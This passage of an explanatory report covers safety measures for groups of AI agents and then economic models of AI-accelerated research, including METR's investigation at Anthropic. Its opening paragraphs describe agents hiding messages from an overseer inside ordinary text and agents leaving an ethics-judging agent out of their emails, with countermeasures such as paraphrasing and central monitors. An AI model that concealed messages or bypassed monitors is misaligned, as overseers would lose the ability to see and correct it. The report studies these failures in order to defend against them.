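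Recording messages helps people find out what happened, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, but it prevents harm only if somebody reads the records in time and acts on them. OpenAI's staff noticed a message board weeks before the attack, but the test continued. Agents can also hide messages within the text that people read, although GPT‑4 failed to get its secrets past the overseer about three quarters of the time. Hammond and colleagues suggest automatically rewording messages while keeping their meaning, which might destroy a hidden code. They caution that watermarks, a related way of hiding information in text, survive such changes surprisingly well.

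Software can also restrict what agents send and confirm who sent it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends fixed message formats, verified identities and a central monitor that can stop the group if the agents spend too much or take conflicting actions. The survey also notes that strict control leaves agents less freedom to work in parallel, and that if everything depends on one monitor, its failure affects the whole group. Verified identities would not have helped much in the consultancy, where the agents already knew who had sent the emails they ignored.

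The evidence for limiting group size is mixed. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 on ethics, while groups of two, four and eight all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85, so most of the decline occurred between one agent and two. With Opus 4.5, scores continued to fall as groups grew to eight. These results are weak evidence about groups of hundreds, where the strongest argument for a limit is that a mistake can spread to more agents.

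Limiting how many others each agent can contact might contain false claims better than limiting the size of the group. In the earlier example, where each agent accepts a false claim 15% of the time, letting every agent write to six others instead of ten lowers *R* from 1.5 to 0.9. The claim then convinces about ten agents on average before dying out, however large the group is. The same limit would also slow the spread of useful discoveries, so a developer would have to decide whether containing false claims or sharing discoveries matters more for the task.

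Clear responsibility should help if Shen and colleagues are right about the cause. A manager could write the ethical limits into every assignment, and one agent could have the duty to judge the whole plan and the power to stop it. The second measure goes further than ordinary review because other agents could not leave that agent out of their emails. The evidence for both measures is indirect. Agents with broad roles raised more concerns, but Shen and colleagues leave organisation-wide rules and dedicated monitoring agents to future work.

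People also need clear responsibilities, especially if the agents belong to different companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the Australian government on agents that work across organisational boundaries. If a bank's agent accepts false information from a supplier's agent and a customer loses money, each company can blame the other. Hyland and colleagues list liability for harm from such interactions among the unsolved problems. Records of which agent sent what, and on whose behalf, would at least give a court some evidence.

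## Models of AI research done by many agents

A group of agents that only saves time can still produce something new if it speeds up AI research. Agents that run experiments on how to improve models do not become more capable themselves, but, as Understanding AI points out, the next model does. Suppose a company needs twelve months of research for each new model (the numbers are invented). If groups of agents cut this to six, then after a year the company has two new models instead of one, and the second can do things the first could not.

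The new model may also be better at research, so the one after it may arrive sooner still. People call this recursive self-improvement. Some expect it to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating. Whether that happens depends partly on how much faster research goes when more agents work on it, and most forecasts assume a number for that speedup.

### The price of speed

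The usual way to express the benefit of extra workers is the exponent λ:

speed ∝ *N*^λ

Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it shows how much workers get in each other's way. To estimate it, one can time two groups on the same job and compare their speeds:

λ = ln(ratio of speeds) / ln(ratio of group sizes)

In Ilin and Richtárik's robot task, six agents were about twice as fast as one, so λ is ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39.

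Toby Ord estimates a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for groups running GPT‑5.6 Sol, which he considers "very much in line" with what economists have found for human teams. Understanding AI reports the range without the measurements behind it, so it is unclear which kinds of task the range applies to.

A group with a λ below 1 finishes sooner than one agent would, but uses more agent-hours in total. The time it needs is proportional to 1/*N*^λ, and all *N* agents work for that time, so total agent-hours are proportional to *N*^(1 − λ). A hundred agents use ten times as many agent-hours as one agent if λ is 0.5, and about four times as many if it is 0.7. The extra agent-hours can be worthwhile for a company racing to release its next model.

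### What the optimistic forecasts assume

The best-known forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that extra researchers are more useful than Ord's estimate suggests. Naam describes two. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research organisation Forethought, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of 1.38. For that to happen, extra researchers would have to make one another more productive.

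The differences become large when the number of researchers rises a hundredfold:

| Assumption | Exponent | Speed with 100 times the labour | Labour needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.38 | 570 times | 1.7 times |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | 100 times | 2 times |
| Ord's upper estimate | 0.7 | 25 times | 2.7 times |
| Ord's lower estimate | 0.5 | 10 times | 4 times |

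An explosion doesn't require an exponent as high as 1, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. With *N* researchers, the growth rate of *A* is

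growth rate = *N*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, *N* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard (again an invented number). If λ is 1, the researchers do twice as much useful research, so progress becomes 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 times as fast. If λ is 0.7, they do 1.62 times as much, and progress becomes 1.08 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they do only 1.41 times as much, and progress slows to 0.94 times its former speed. Under these assumptions, progress speeds up at one end of Ord's range and slows down at the other.

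### Research that has to happen in order

All these models assume that a company with enough researchers could make progress as fast as it liked. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers there are, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

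AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each experiment. Amdahl's law describes this limit for a single task, and here it applies to a whole field of research.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Anthropic's teams of agents are one example. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If the technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion happens as in the usual models. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If it lags far enough behind, automation may raise the rate of progress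 once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell also worries that copies of a model share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But agents can start work with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so replacing people with agents could bring a large one-time gain. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he complains that forecasters have left out a quantity that could determine when it happens.

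### Naam's objection

Naam is more sceptical and doubts that larger groups are much better at solving harder problems. He argues that further progress in AI will probably require conceptual breakthroughs, and that even a billion copies of today's models might not keep producing them.

He ranks the possible returns to adding agents from best to worst. In the best case, doubling the number of agents at least doubles the output. Next is a power law with an exponent below 1. Doubling the output then takes 4 times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. Logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, rank third, and anything weaker than logarithmic ranks last.

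Naam places the best data on large teams in the last two categories. If every doubling of software efficiency required a fixed percentage more research than the one before, logarithmic returns would be too weak to sustain an explosion. The research needed for each doubling would grow exponentially, while each doubling of the workforce would add only the same small amount to its output.

He finds a similar pattern at OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is ln 1.6 / ln 124, or about 0.1, near the bottom of his scale. He roughly estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

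### What test scores leave out

Much of Naam's argument relies on test scores, which can make extra agents look less useful for research than they are. Suppose a score rises by ten points each time an agent does ten times as much work. With a λ of 0.5, 100 agents do in one hour what one agent does in ten, so they score ten points more than one agent working for an hour. Ten thousand agents do in an hour what one agent does in 100, so they score 20 points more. The score rises with the logarithm of the number of agents while the groups' speed follows Ord's power law, so Naam's and Ord's findings can both be true.

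Logarithmic scores also do not have to mean slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number. Historically, ten times as much training compute has added about 15 points, so the index is logarithmic in compute. If researchers triple the efficiency of training every year, that alone adds about seven points a year. What matters is how fast extra agents can multiply efficiency, and their scores on a fixed set of problems do not measure this.

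The objection is stronger when a score stops rising no matter how long the agents work, because more speed then cannot make up for missing insight. In Anthropic's tests with Opus 5.5, extra agents mainly saved time, and the results do not show larger groups overcoming such a limit.

OpenAI's figures are a better guide to real research than a test score, but they don't measure λ either. A researcher can use more tokens because more agents are running, each agent thinks for longer, or the agents have taken on different work. The number of experiments also doesn't show how useful each one was. If agents help researchers choose better experiments, 1.6 times as many experiments could bring more than 1.6 times the progress.

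However, evidence on the quality of agents' research supports Naam. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and no human help. They completed the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors gave the agents' versions scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what was worth publishing, were bad at abandoning failed approaches, and responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design.

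More agents would help with the engineering but might all share the same poor judgement. But two papers are a small sample, and they provide little evidence about narrower problems, such as making a training program faster, where agents can measure their progress.

### Whether better-trained groups would do better

The returns to adding agents could improve, because they depend on how agents work together as well as on the task. For example, Cursor's new rules for cooperation removed most of the conflicts between agents without a change of model. A λ measured under the old rules would have greatly understated the returns under the new ones. Understanding AI expects training in cooperation to have a similar effect. It adds that Park and colleagues saw the largest benefits on long tasks where agents can check their progress, which describes much of AI research.

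But training cannot remove every limit in Trammell's model. Even if agents learn not to duplicate one another's work, they may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish. Wang and colleagues also found that communication helped a stronger model less than a weaker one, so λ may not rise steadily as models improve.

### Agents and experiments need the same chips

An AI company that suddenly gained a million researchers would still have the same number of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, extra agents may mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. This would explain why OpenAI's researchers could use so many more tokens without running many more experiments.

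Agents might get around the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully or using fewer resources for each one. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the co-authors, had earlier tried to measure how far research labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

Running the agents also takes chips that could be used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The present share is unknown, though Cunningham and colleagues think spending on such use is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If the share keeps growing, fewer chips will be left for experiments unless the company gets more chips or the agents need less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the world's supply of AI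 chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Noam Brown does not expect groups of agents to make AI research a hundred times as fast any time soon, though he does not rule out a threefold speed-up. By Ord's range, a threefold speed-up would take five to nine times the present research labour, and a hundredfold speed-up would take 720 to 10,000 times. OpenAI has already run 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem, but a hundredfold speed-up could require multiplying its whole research effort by 10,000, including the experiments.

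### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the feedback has to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no more people or chips. It happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

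The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's model it equals λ/β. Both have recently tripled each year by their estimates, so this term is about 1. The third term comes from the relationship between training compute and the ECI, where each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute adds about 6.5 points. The middle term therefore has to be at least

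1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise productivity by that much.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Early in that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic's engineers said it made them about four times as productive. If research became four times as productive over 16 points, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%.

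That is a little over half the threshold, a much smaller gap than Naam's. Part of the difference may come from how productivity is measured. The number of experiments at OpenAI rose 1.6-fold. If research productivity had risen by only that much over the same 16 points, the gain would be about 3% per point, or a fifth of the threshold. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies and periods, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts experiments or asks engineers.

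Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve, so an average over 16 points may understate what the latest points contribute. Their estimate of the return to research may not apply to agents, because it comes from years when people did most of the work. If agents duplicate one another's work more than people do, the return would be lower and the threshold higher. Ord's comparison with human teams suggests that the difference between agents and people may be small.

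Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Suppose a training process has two parts that cost the same, and agents can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's cost to a tenth makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and cutting it to a hundredth raises this only to 1.98. Progress would speed up and then stall until somebody improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

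For the same reason, agents could quickly get better at optimising software without getting much better at the harder-to-check work that matters to the rest of the economy. The calculation also leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better models earn the company more money, which it spends on chips.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on these questions comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked there for 11 weeks, with access to staff, unreleased models' test scores, information about how Anthropic trains its models, and records of spending on agents. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers 1.3 to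 3 times as fast plausible.

Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best estimate is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, the simplest reading is that AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2.

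The public cannot check most of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR as writing that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have helped other developers go faster. He agrees with many of the conclusions but thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

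Employees report much larger gains in their own productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models were fewer than about 4.6 ECI points apart, a doubling would exceed the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

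But METR calls these polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up a company. With Ord's range for λ, doubling the pace of progress would take only 2.7 to 4 times the research labour, far less than 12. Either the employees overestimate the benefit, or much of their extra work does not lead to better models.

METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, when it criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, and for overlooking the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before AI could do all of the work. The same month, METR (2026) published its own survey, which asked technical workers separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work became. Cunningham and colleagues put the gains reported in that survey at 1.4 to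 2 times, much closer to the change in Anthropic's pace than to the poll results.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, which counts against the more pessimistic models. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Still, Anthropic apparently doubled its pace without running into the shortage of experiments that OpenAI's figures seem to suggest.

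A doubled pace does not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout, and a company that goes from using AI a little to using it heavily could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, but Zvi, who also considers the risk substantial, thinks some people have changed their forecasts too much. The next year of data should be more informative, because a self-sustaining process would have to go well beyond twice the old pace.

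METR's published conclusions do not attribute a specific share of the acceleration to agents working in parallel. The 80% covers every use of AI, and staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own. Some of that assistance probably comes from groups of agents, since one person can direct several at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers already do this, which makes it harder to judge AI's effect from the time each task takes. If a programmer spends the same hour on four tasks, recording an hour for each would miss most of the gain.

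Trammell suggests an experiment that would isolate the effect of the number of agents. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.
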